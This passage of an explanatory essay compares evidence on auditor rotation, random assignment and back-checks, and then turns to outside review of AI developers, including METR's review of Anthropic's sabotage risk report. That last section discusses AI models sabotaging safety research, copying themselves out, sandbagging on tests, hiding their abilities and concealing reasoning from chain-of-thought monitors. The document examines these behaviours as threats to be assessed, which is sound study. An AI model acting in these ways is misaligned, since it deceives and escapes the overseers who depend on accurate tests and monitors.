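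Results were more favorable to firm rotation in several countries that had tried it, including Italy, Brazil and Turkey, although one Italian study found that audit quality improved only for clients of firms outside the Big Four. In South Korea and Indonesia, which adopted firm rotation and later abandoned it, studies found that audit quality fell under the rule and recovered afterwards. The effect seems to depend on the country, and nobody has convincingly explained why.

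### Changing the partner and the firm in Italy

Italy's double rule let researchers separate the two kinds of rotation. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) studied Italian companies from 2006 to 2012. One of its main measures was *abnormal accruals*. Accruals are the part of a company's profit that it has not received in cash, such as a sale the customer has yet to pay for. Managers can overstate profit by inflating accruals, so researchers treat unusually large ones as a sign that the auditor was too lenient.

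These earnings-based measures fell by 26% to 36% after a change of partner, which is an improvement. A change of firm brought no further improvement. Share prices also followed reported profits more closely after a change of partner and less closely after a change of firm, which suggests that investors welcomed new partners but not new firms.

The study by Horton and colleagues can't show whether partner rotation is enough by itself, because Italy never had it without firm rotation during the modern period. The obvious reading of the results is that it is enough. However, the partners in the sample all knew that a different firm would eventually take over and might expose their mistakes. Horton and colleagues suggest that without that threat, a new partner might have been less willing to correct a colleague's work.

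### First-year errors in the Netherlands

The Dutch parliament adopted a rule in 2012 requiring companies to rotate audit firms, then postponed it and later dropped it in favour of the EU's. By then many companies had already changed audit firms. De Jong, Hijink and in ’t Veld (2020) found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation for Listed Companies* that 74 of 114 Dutch listed companies did so between the financial years 2012 and 2016.

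The reported finding that errors are more likely in an audit firm's first year with a client comes from a survey of opinions, not a count of errors. Of about 170 people who answered the question, 57% thought the risk of deficiencies was higher in a first-year audit and 18% disagreed. Many of the respondents were auditors, who know the work well but also have an interest in keeping their clients.

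Opinions about rotation can also change with experience. Florio describes practitioners in South Africa who expected firm rotation to be costly. Florio also describes audit committee chairs there who tried it early and found the new firm's fresh perspective better, and the loss of knowledge less serious, than they had expected.

De Jong and colleagues also checked the companies' annual reports for seven signs of a strict or independent auditor, such as a qualified opinion or a late report. Only one was related to rotation. In the old firm's last year, the odds that a company issued a profit warning or wrote down an asset were about a third of those in other years. This is the opposite of what the embarrassment effect predicts. It may mean that departing auditors lose interest, but a profit warning often has nothing to do with the auditor, and de Jong and colleagues do not consider the result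 robust.

Fees are a more concrete reason to worry about the first year. Among the largest Dutch companies, the typical fee fell by 6.6% when a new audit firm took over, although the new firm had more to learn. Audit firms seem to accept less money for a prestigious client. One respondent claimed that first-year fees were often half of what the work cost. At least one company used the change to cut its subsidiaries' audits to the legal minimum, so rotation reduced the depth of its audit.

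The rule did not open the market to more competition either. The Big Four still dominated it, and two smaller firms stopped auditing public-interest entities in 2019. Even so, 66% of respondents thought a maximum term was desirable, because most believed it made auditors more independent. They were divided on whether it improved audits.

### Partner rotation in China and the United States

Some of the best evidence for partner rotation comes from China, where audit firms must report their listed clients' pre-audit profits to the Ministry of Finance. Researchers can compare these figures with the published ones to see when the auditor made the company correct its accounts. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used these corrections to measure audit quality.

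They found more corrections in the departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first year. The sample covered 6,341 annual audits from 2006 to 2010, according to CUHK Business School, where Zhang works. The increase in the final year fits the embarrassment effect, because the departing partner has a reason to correct errors before a successor sees them. The increase in the first year suggests that the new partner still finds errors to correct.

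Some Chinese audit partners have found a way around the rule. *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* describes many who stepped off an audit in their fourth year and returned a year later. They were less likely to issue critical opinions in the year before the break and in the two years after their return, although the companies' reporting got worse. The partners who filled in for them did no better than usual, perhaps because they knew the old partner was coming back.

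American data point the other way. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses confidential PCAOB records on 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014. The records cover 3,852 changes of partner, 62% of them at the five-year limit. On average, audit quality did not decline over a partner's term, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it.

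The researchers checked many measures, including accruals, restatements (corrections of past accounts), critical opinions and PCAOB inspection results. The sample was large enough to detect a change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's assets per year of a partner's term. The main exception was that companies announced more restatements in the two years after a new partner arrived.

Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for an American partner to become complacent, or that strict regulators and the threat of lawsuits keep partners alert. The first explanation can't by itself explain why the Chinese results differ, because China's limit is also five years. Part of the difference may come from the measures used, because the Chinese data include errors that the auditor corrected before publication, and published American accounts largely don't show such corrections.

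American firms may also weaken partner rotation by having the new partner on a large audit shadow the old one before taking over, as often happens. This avoids disruption, but the new partner then learns what to look for from the person whose work they are meant to reassess. In their first year, new partners also spend more hours on the audit while the firm earns lower fees, so rotation costs the firm money even if it does not improve the accounts.

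The same records contain 431 changes of audit firm. PCAOB inspectors were more likely to find a fault in the new firm's first audit, which supports the Dutch respondents' fears. The new firm was also more likely to report a serious weakness in the client's controls. But these changes were voluntary, and a company that changes its auditor may already be in trouble.

Gipper and colleagues also found that firms sometimes remove a partner before the five-year limit without an obvious reason such as retirement. Restatements and serious inspection findings were more common in the year before such a change, which suggests that firms already replace some partners whose work is poor.

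### Why these measures miss a fake vendor

Most of these studies are of little use to a charity that wants to know whether its suppliers exist. They measure whether an auditor resisted pressure to exaggerate profits, but someone can steal money through a fake vendor without exaggerating profits.

Take abnormal accruals, the most common kind of earnings measure. At their simplest, total accruals are:

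accruals = profit − cash from operations

Suppose a manufacturer is on course for a profit of $8 million and cash from operations of $7 million, so its accruals, the difference between the two, would be $1 million. The purchasing manager then steals $90,000 through the fake cleaning company. The manufacturer records the payments as cleaning costs, so profit falls to $7.91 million, and the cash paid out reduces cash from operations to $6.91 million. Accruals are still $1 million, so an auditor who exposed the fake vendor and one who missed it would get the same score.

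Other measures have similar gaps. Companies rarely restate their accounts for a theft below the materiality threshold. Auditors warn that a company may fail because of its finances, not because the cleaners it pays don't exist. Investors can't react to a fraud that nobody has found. Even the Chinese corrections include only errors that change the reported profit, and wrongly labelling a payment as cleaning may not change it.

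So whether or not a study finds a benefit from rotation, it doesn't show whether rotation helps auditors find fake vendors. Evidence on what new auditors discover has to come from other sources.

### Arthur Andersen's clients and returning factory inspectors

One source of evidence is the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, in 2002. All its clients had to find new auditors at about the same time, whether or not they had anything to hide, which avoids much of the problem with voluntary changes. Dyck, Morse and Zingales, in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, compared how often existing frauds came to light at Andersen's former clients and at other companies.

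They estimate how much fraud ordinary scrutiny exposes by comparing former Andersen clients, which received extra scrutiny, with other companies. Suppose investigators expose fraud at 9% of former Andersen clients and 3% of other companies. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients, then ordinary scrutiny exposes 3 ÷ 9, or one fraud in three. If the extra scrutiny missed some, ordinary scrutiny exposes a smaller share.

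Their estimate for normal times is one in three. They also estimate that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in a given year. The result holds only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which is debatable given what happened at Enron.

The study also examined a change of auditor under conditions that favored finding problems. The new auditors knew that their predecessor had failed disgracefully, and that journalists, regulators and investors were watching the same companies. A firm that takes over after ten years because the law requires it has no such reason for suspicion. The study shows that a hard second look finds a lot, but a routine change of auditor may not lead to one.

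Factory inspections more closely resemble checking whether a supplier or an employee exists, because inspectors can directly observe what they are checking. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Inspection teams reported fewer violations when a member had inspected the factory before.

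This could mean that returning inspectors had become friendly with the managers and reported less of what they found, or that they had stopped noticing familiar problems. A count of reported violations can't distinguish the two. Factories may also have fixed some problems since the previous visit, so the finding depends on how well the study allowed for that. It is still some of the best evidence from on-site inspections that changing the individual inspector helps.

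### When a second auditor adds discovery

Suppose each of two auditors has a 5% chance of finding a fake vendor. If they fail independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the chance that at least one finds it is 9.75%. If they have the same blind spot, the second auditor misses everything the first missed, and the chance stays at 5%.

Real pairs of auditors can fall between these cases or do better than either. Let *q* be the chance that the second auditor finds a fake vendor that the first has missed. Then:

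chance that at least one finds it = 5% + 95% × q

| What the second auditor does | q | Chance that at least one finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Vouches the same forged invoices in the same way | 0% | 5% |
| Has an equal but independent chance | 5% | 9.75% |
| Visits the supplier or traces the money | 90% | 90.5% |

In the last case the change of auditor contributes almost nothing. The first auditor could have reached 90% alone by running the deeper test.

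Two auditors can fail independently if they differ in ways that matter to the forger, such as using different tests or getting their evidence from different people. A new partner in the same firm usually inherits the firm's methods, its files and most of the team, so *q* is probably close to zero for a well-forged invoice. A new firm may do somewhat better, but it follows the same auditing standards, which let it accept a document that looks genuine. At Parmalat, Deloitte relied on the old firm's work on Bonlat, so that bank balance hardly got a second audit. A new firm chosen by the same managers may also share the old one's reluctance to offend them, while a firm assigned by a regulator might not.

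The clearest contrast is Wirecard, where KPMG refused to accept the kind of trustee letters that had satisfied EY. KPMG had specific allegations to investigate and a higher standard of proof, and a rotation rule provides neither.

Timing limits the benefit further, because a rotation rule brings in the second auditor only when the first one leaves. If a billing scheme lasts 14 months, the median in the ACFE's survey, and starts at a random point in a ten-year term, there is only about a 12% chance that the company changes audit firms during the scheme. With a five-year limit for partners, the chance of a change of partner is about 23%. Rotation is better suited to long frauds like the one in Dixon, which lasted two decades.

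When a company changes auditors, EU law requires the outgoing firm to give the new one a file on the client. De Jong and colleagues found that a fuller file was the improvement their respondents most often wanted. It would reduce first-year errors, but it would also show the new auditor which areas the old one considered safe. One respondent objected that a closely regulated handover is hard to reconcile with a fresh perspective. An incoming auditor could get some of the file's benefit and keep some of the fresh perspective by choosing and checking a sample of suppliers and employees before opening the file.

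## Who chooses, pays and re-checks the auditor

A rotation rule makes a company change its auditor, but the company still chooses and pays the next one. This weakens the main argument for rotation, which is that an audit firm in its last year with a client expects no more fees from that client. The firm still has other clients to win, and some of them may want an auditor with a reputation for leniency. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on designing outside audits of AI, argues that an outside audit may be no different in practice from a self-audit if the audited party picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may examine, and faces few consequences afterwards.

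In the Indian state of Gujarat, an audit firm could check the same factory for at most three years in a row. The factory chose and paid each firm, and the audits were largely worthless despite the three-year limit.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by an outside auditor. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution and reports to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The regulator can close a factory that exceeds pollution limits and can revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate.

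Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Because the fee was so far below that cost, auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

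The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 of them at random for the new system, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the factory.
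- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the original. These were the *back-checks*.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated a score for each pollutant:

score = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) ÷ standard deviation of the back-check readings

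They averaged the scores for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, then averaged the two results. A perfect match scored zero, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### Readings just under the limit

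Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors under that system had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit for particulates (the soot and dust in chimney smoke), with 73% in the narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself.

The auditors had been making up numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Factories trying to spend as little as possible on filters might also cluster just under the limit, but the back-checks found only 19% of factories in that band and 59% above the limit.

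Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system the share fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Auditors under the new system still falsely reported some particulate readings, putting 39% of factories in the narrow band, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories in the new system. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't fully explain the improvement.

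Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories under the old system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the highest readings.

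The dirtiest factories made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limits barely rose. This matches how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was slightly above. Honest audits seem to have changed a factory's behaviour only when the regulator was likely to act on them.

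### Which part did the work

The experiment can't show how much each part contributed, because every factory in the new system got the same package. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the parts separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. An auditor could keep a higher fee without doing more work. Back-checks would be less effective if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little could not afford to take the readings.

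Two comparisons, neither randomised, offer clues about the effects of individual parts of the new system. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at factories in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to factories under the old one. Late in the experiment, auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also reported more accurately at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those reports too.

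The bonus alone was probably not enough to keep auditors honest. The researchers estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per audit, but the gap between the highest and lowest pay was only 17,500 rupees. An auditor who faked everything would still have made more money than an honest one, so the fear of losing future work or a certificate presumably mattered too. With a 20% chance of a back-check, faking one audit is unprofitable on average only if the penalty exceeds 130,000 rupees (26,000 ÷ 0.20), or about three audits' fees.

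### What a second auditor can re-measure

Back-checks suit pollution audits because a second team can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the readings. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little. But an honest auditor's readings should fall below the back-check only about half the time, so the chance that ten independent readings would all fall below is about one in a thousand (0.5^10).

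Many claims are harder to re-measure. A second auditor who visits a supplier's office can't see whether the cleaners came one evening last March. Two honest auditors can disagree about the value of a bank's loans. A second tester could repeat a test on the same version of an AI model, but could not re-measure a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A back-check also has to examine the subject of the audit directly. If the engineering colleges had only reread the auditors' reports, they would have seen plausible numbers just under the limit.

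The timing of re-checks also has to be unpredictable. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* examined accounting firms' checks of their own audits. Audit teams could often predict which audits the firm would inspect and put extra work into those. After a good rating, they went back to their earlier level of effort.

### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. Software picks each factory's auditor, so neither auditors nor officials have any say, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. Factories now pay the fixed fee.

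The state did not adopt the on-site back-checks. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) that officials were still reviewing the audit reports themselves that year. They gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Without back-checks, it is hard to know whether the rest of the reform still works.

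India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has issued national rules for environmental audits. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random and leave fees to later guidelines. But they also list an auditor's tasks as including audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the business itself), so it is unclear how far random assignment will extend.

### Designated auditors in South Korea

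Under a South Korean law that took effect in November 2018, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six years must accept one designated by the financial authorities for the next three. The rule covers listed companies and large unlisted ones whose owners also manage them. Lawmakers were responding to a 5.7 trillion won fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering that the company's auditor had missed.

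The company still pays the auditor. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment* reports that the average audit fee for listed companies rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million in 2021. Designation caused only part of the increase, because the same reforms also introduced standard audit hours and audits of companies' internal controls.

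Studies disagree about whether companies got better audits for the money. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found that designation was associated with better reporting. Their main measure was earnings smoothing, in which managers shift profit between years to make it look steady. *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions*, a 2020 study of companies that try to manage their earnings, also concluded that designation may improve audits. But Asia Business Daily reported that the Korean Accounting Association, in research commissioned by the financial regulator, found no clear improvement in audit quality from the reforms.

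The Korean-language study *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* found that audit quality fell when designation ended and companies could choose their auditors again. The fall was sharpest from the last designated year to the next. This suggests that the power to choose matters, but the new auditor's inexperience with the client may also explain part of the fall. Audit quality was no worse at companies that changed auditors because designation had ended than at those that changed for other reasons.

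### Random assignment in Italian towns

Italy made a more complete change for its town councils, whose accounts need an outside auditor's approval. Mayors used to choose the auditor, but a reform passed in 2011 introduced selection by random draw, which took effect in each town when the current auditor's three-year term ended.

*From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early to randomly assigned auditors with towns that switched later. Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, both figures were 1% or less. Towns with a randomly assigned auditor spent 9% more on repaying debt, and their net budget surplus rose by 8%. The effects were stronger where the previous auditor had been in a first term and could still be reappointed, as one would expect if auditors had been trying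 to please the mayor.

Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors conflict of interest*, studied the same reform and found that towns' reported finances got worse and that numerical signs of fraud fell in towns with low social capital. Stricter auditors could explain either a rise or a fall in surpluses, since they might make a town fix its budget or admit that it was already in trouble, but the reform can't have both raised and lowered the average surplus. Together, the two studies support the view that the choice of auditor affects the accounts, but they don't support a confident estimate of how.

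### Two auditors at once

In a *joint audit*, two firms audit the same company and sign one opinion. France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966, while Denmark dropped its requirement in 2005. The company still chooses and pays both firms, but a manager who wants a favourable opinion has to persuade both.

In a joint audit, only one of the two firms might check a given record. If one firm audits the factories and the other audits the shops, only the first can catch a fake supplier to a factory. *Mandatory joint audits in France and Denmark*, by the French audit regulator H3C, acknowledges that some pairs of firms have divided the work unevenly. Denmark had no specific rule on how to divide it.

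There is little evidence on whether joint audits improve audit quality. Mazars' *Joint audit series, Part 3* cites a 2012 study which found that Swedish companies that chose joint audits had better credit ratings than others. But Mazars sells joint audits, and a well-run company may be more willing to pay for a second auditor. H3C (2022), which favours joint audits, describes the research on their cost as inconclusive.

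### Inspecting the auditor's files

In the United States, companies choose their own auditors, but the PCAOB inspects a selection of the audits. Congress set up the PCAOB, a private nonprofit corporation, in 2002 to oversee auditors. According to the PCAOB's *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, inspectors examine the evidence behind the auditor's opinion and check whether the auditor followed the standards. This can include reviewing the questions the auditor asked about fraud.

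These inspections seem to change how auditors behave. DeFond and Lennox (2015) found in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* that when inspectors reported more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later issued more critical opinions. The clients who received them did have weak controls, so the auditors were not just protecting themselves. Fees rose as well. Audits improved even though, as DeFond and Lennox point out, higher fees and critical opinions both make a client more likely to dismiss its auditor.

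But inspecting an auditor's file differs from a Gujarat-style back-check. A deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, says only one of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025 led to a correction of the accounts. An inspector could fault an auditor for never testing payments to suppliers, but if the auditor did test them and was fooled by a good forgery, the file would look complete.

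The table compares the likely effects of the four arrangements on the two parts of audit quality:

| Arrangement | Discovering problems | Reporting them honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's full package | Better, because the fee covers real measurements and back-checks expose skipped ones | Much better, because the factory can't reward leniency |
| South Korea's designated auditors | Perhaps slightly better, if auditors spend more hours | Probably better during the three designated years |
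| Joint audits | Better only if the firms test the same things independently | Perhaps better, because the company must persuade two firms |
| PCAOB inspections | Better where auditors were skipping required tests | Better, at least for weak internal controls |

### Costs, poor matches and captured regulators

Companies object most often to the cost. The new fee in Gujarat was nearly twice the usual price, although the usual price did not cover a real audit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the reform's full cost at $1,300 per factory and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, and they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The benefits of a stricter financial audit are harder to estimate in dollars. The researchers had raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment did not test who would fund one permanently.

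Random assignment can also produce a poor match, such as a bank assigned an auditor that has never audited a bank. In a later version of the Italian study, Vannutelli found that the reform had larger effects where the assigned auditor had more expertise. Regulators can choose at random from only the qualified firms and assign them for several years, as Duflo and colleagues suggest for clients whose accounts take time to learn. This is harder for the largest companies because few firms can audit them. If only three can, a company that has won over one of them still has a one-in-three chance of being assigned that firm.

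The most difficult objection is that a company that once had to find a lenient audit firm could instead try to influence the regulator that assigns auditors. A random draw makes this harder than an official's personal choice would, but officials still decide which firms are on the list, how much those firms earn and whether anyone acts on their reports. The people doing the back-checks may also start colluding with the auditors, which a two-year experiment could easily miss. Politicians can also reverse the reform. In December 2019, during budget negotiations with the national government, Italy's large municipalities won back the right to appoint the heads of their own audit committees.

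## What outside reviewers of AI developers are shown

Six American AI companies have made a voluntary promise to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, but the promise doesn't specify what the auditors will see. The research organisation METR has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models, and those reviews give some idea of what the auditors might see. METR saw much more evidence than the public did, but nearly all of it came from Anthropic.

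### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The document is two pages long, and one of those pages is for signatures.

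The companies committed themselves to four layers of control, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, in training and in use, and that stop it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix any problems
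- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended"
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above

Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way, with internal auditors, an external auditor and an audit committee of the board. The question the external auditor answers under the accord also resembles the one in a Type 2 SOC 2 report, and an auditor can't answer it properly by reading a policy.

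But the accord gives the auditor no stated right to see anything in particular, and it does not define "independent". The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and there is no commitment to publish them. A company could hire a research group that tests models or a firm closer to the accounting world, such as Schellman, and these two kinds of auditor would probably ask for quite different evidence. Schellman sells AI assurance, and its chief executive criticised the accord in an opinion article (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*).

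Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. It also carries no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. They also quote critics, including Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

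### The deadlines of December 3

The accord set no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some on December 3 at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, whose chair, Jay Clayton, used to run the SEC. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same date.

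Auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company that signs a contract on December 31 will have met its own deadline even if the auditor reports nothing for two years.

The dates are also in an awkward order, because the auditor arrives a month before the company must have any standards to audit against. This could be useful if the auditor can criticise the draft standards. But the company writes the standards, so an auditor could honestly conclude that its controls operate as intended even if the standards are very weak. Financial auditors have less of this problem because the companies they audit don't write the accounting rules.

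The scope of the auditor's job is also unclear. A White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* described the job as "to monitor model safety". That sounds broader than the accord's task of checking whether controls work, because the auditor would have to examine the models themselves, which an auditor following the accord could skip.

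### What the law adds

Laws in California and New York are stricter about false statements than about outside checks. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but it does not require developers to use outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

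New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's model and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and lets the European Commission fine a developer that answers a formal request with incorrect or misleading information. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

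Rules against false statements mainly affect reporting, because they make it riskier to lie about a known problem. They do less to help people discover problems. Under California's exception, a developer that wrongly but reasonably believed a safeguard was working would not break the law by saying so, and someone would still have to discover the error.

### What Anthropic gave METR in 2025

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI models can do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

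Anthropic had considered nine ways this could happen. For example, a model might spoil research on safety, tamper with the training data of future models, or copy itself out of the company's computers. Anthropic also made three general claims about Opus 4:

- it was unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of work on its own
- it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks
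- it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next

METR received redacted and unredacted versions of the report, along with a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. It also saw samples of data from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4's behaviour, and the internal evidence behind a decision that the model had not crossed an autonomy threshold in the company's safety framework.

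Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a questionnaire about assumptions that METR expected its conclusion to depend on. The answers resemble the written representations that managers sign for a financial auditor. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

METR then asked for more detail on how Anthropic had checked that its monitoring was accurate, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" seen in early versions of the model, and how it had calculated the increase in computing power between models. Anthropic's staff replied in writing or in calls. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents behind it.

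METR could question the people who had done the work, which is much better access than Brundage and colleagues found outside reviewers usually get. But all the nonpublic evidence METR lists came from Anthropic.

| Question | METR's evidence | How far METR could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the redactions hide anything important? | Both versions of the report | Directly, by comparing them |
| Does the conclusion follow from the evidence? | The full report | Directly, by reading it |
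| How long a software task can the model do? | METR's own earlier tests of Claude models | Directly, since METR ran the tests |
| How did the model behave in Anthropic's safety tests? | Results and samples of data from Anthropic | METR could read the samples but had not run the tests |
| How much more computing power went into the new model? | Anthropic's calculation | METR could ask how Anthropic did it, but not measure it |
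| Had any employee raised the alarm? | Anthropic's answer | Only by asking the company |

METR had already run its tests of software ability and did not run them for the review. The results still informed its view of the models and gave it a measurement of its own to compare with Anthropic's first claim.

The question about whistleblowers was a good one, because many workplace frauds come to light through tips from employees. But employees would be a better source than the company, which may not know about a complaint that an employee took elsewhere and could answer no if it wanted to hide one.

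### Checking the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR found that they were fairly small, that the public version marked every one accurately, and that Anthropic's reasons for them were acceptable. Those reasons were to avoid helping people misuse its models and to keep commercially sensitive details from competitors.

Only a few of the redactions mattered to METR's assessment. They concerned how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between an older model and Opus 4, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. Part of the evidence was an estimate of *effective compute*, the computing power a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its methods. METR agreed that Anthropic should keep the estimate private, but recommended that the public version summarise what was missing. Anthropic then disclosed that it had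 shared such an estimate with METR, and added some details about the two models.

A member of the public therefore has to trust METR's account of the estimate, and METR has to trust Anthropic's calculation. Trusting METR is fairly safe, because it has little reason to misreport a number it has seen, but the review gives no new reason to trust Anthropic's calculation.

### Weak arguments that METR caught

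METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low and found no flaw serious enough to overturn that conclusion. It rated 16 of Anthropic's claims, agreeing with 14 and mostly agreeing with the two about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals.

The report improved during METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. Financial auditors also get errors corrected before publication, mostly out of public view. METR made part of that process visible by publishing the counts.

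Several of the remaining issues were arguments that did not support Anthropic's conclusions. For example, Anthropic had cited how easily Opus 4 could be tricked into ignoring its instructions as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR thought this was "barely any evidence", because a model can be easy to trick and still be very capable.

Another argument concerned *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Anthropic wrote that it had trained Opus 4 hard for reliable performance, and that such training would make sandbagging very difficult. METR objected that Anthropic had not described the training. If the training had concentrated on short tasks, a model might still have been able to sandbag on long ones.

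Anthropic also argued that a scheming model would gain little by seeming weak, since people give weak models fewer opportunities to do damage. METR disagreed, arguing that a patient model might hide its abilities so that researchers would misjudge how fast AI was progressing, and wait for a better chance.

METR also questioned how Anthropic had measured ability, because Anthropic had not reported results with very expensive *scaffolding*, the software around a model that helps it carry out a task. A scaffold might, for instance, run the model 1,000 times and take the most common answer. METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete software tasks of an hour or more with such help. It did not think this made sabotage likely, because the method would be costly and sabotage would require far more ability than hour-long tasks do.

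METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden reasoning. Models like Opus 4 can write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read this *chain of thought*. Anthropic claimed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR answered that Anthropic had not made clear which tasks counted as complex, and that the model might act on a simple bad motive almost instinctively, without needing to write it down.

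This is more likely if training has put pressure on the chain of thought. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. METR asked Anthropic how much of this pressure there had been. So even a dispute about logic depended on a fact about the model's training, which METR had to get from the developer.

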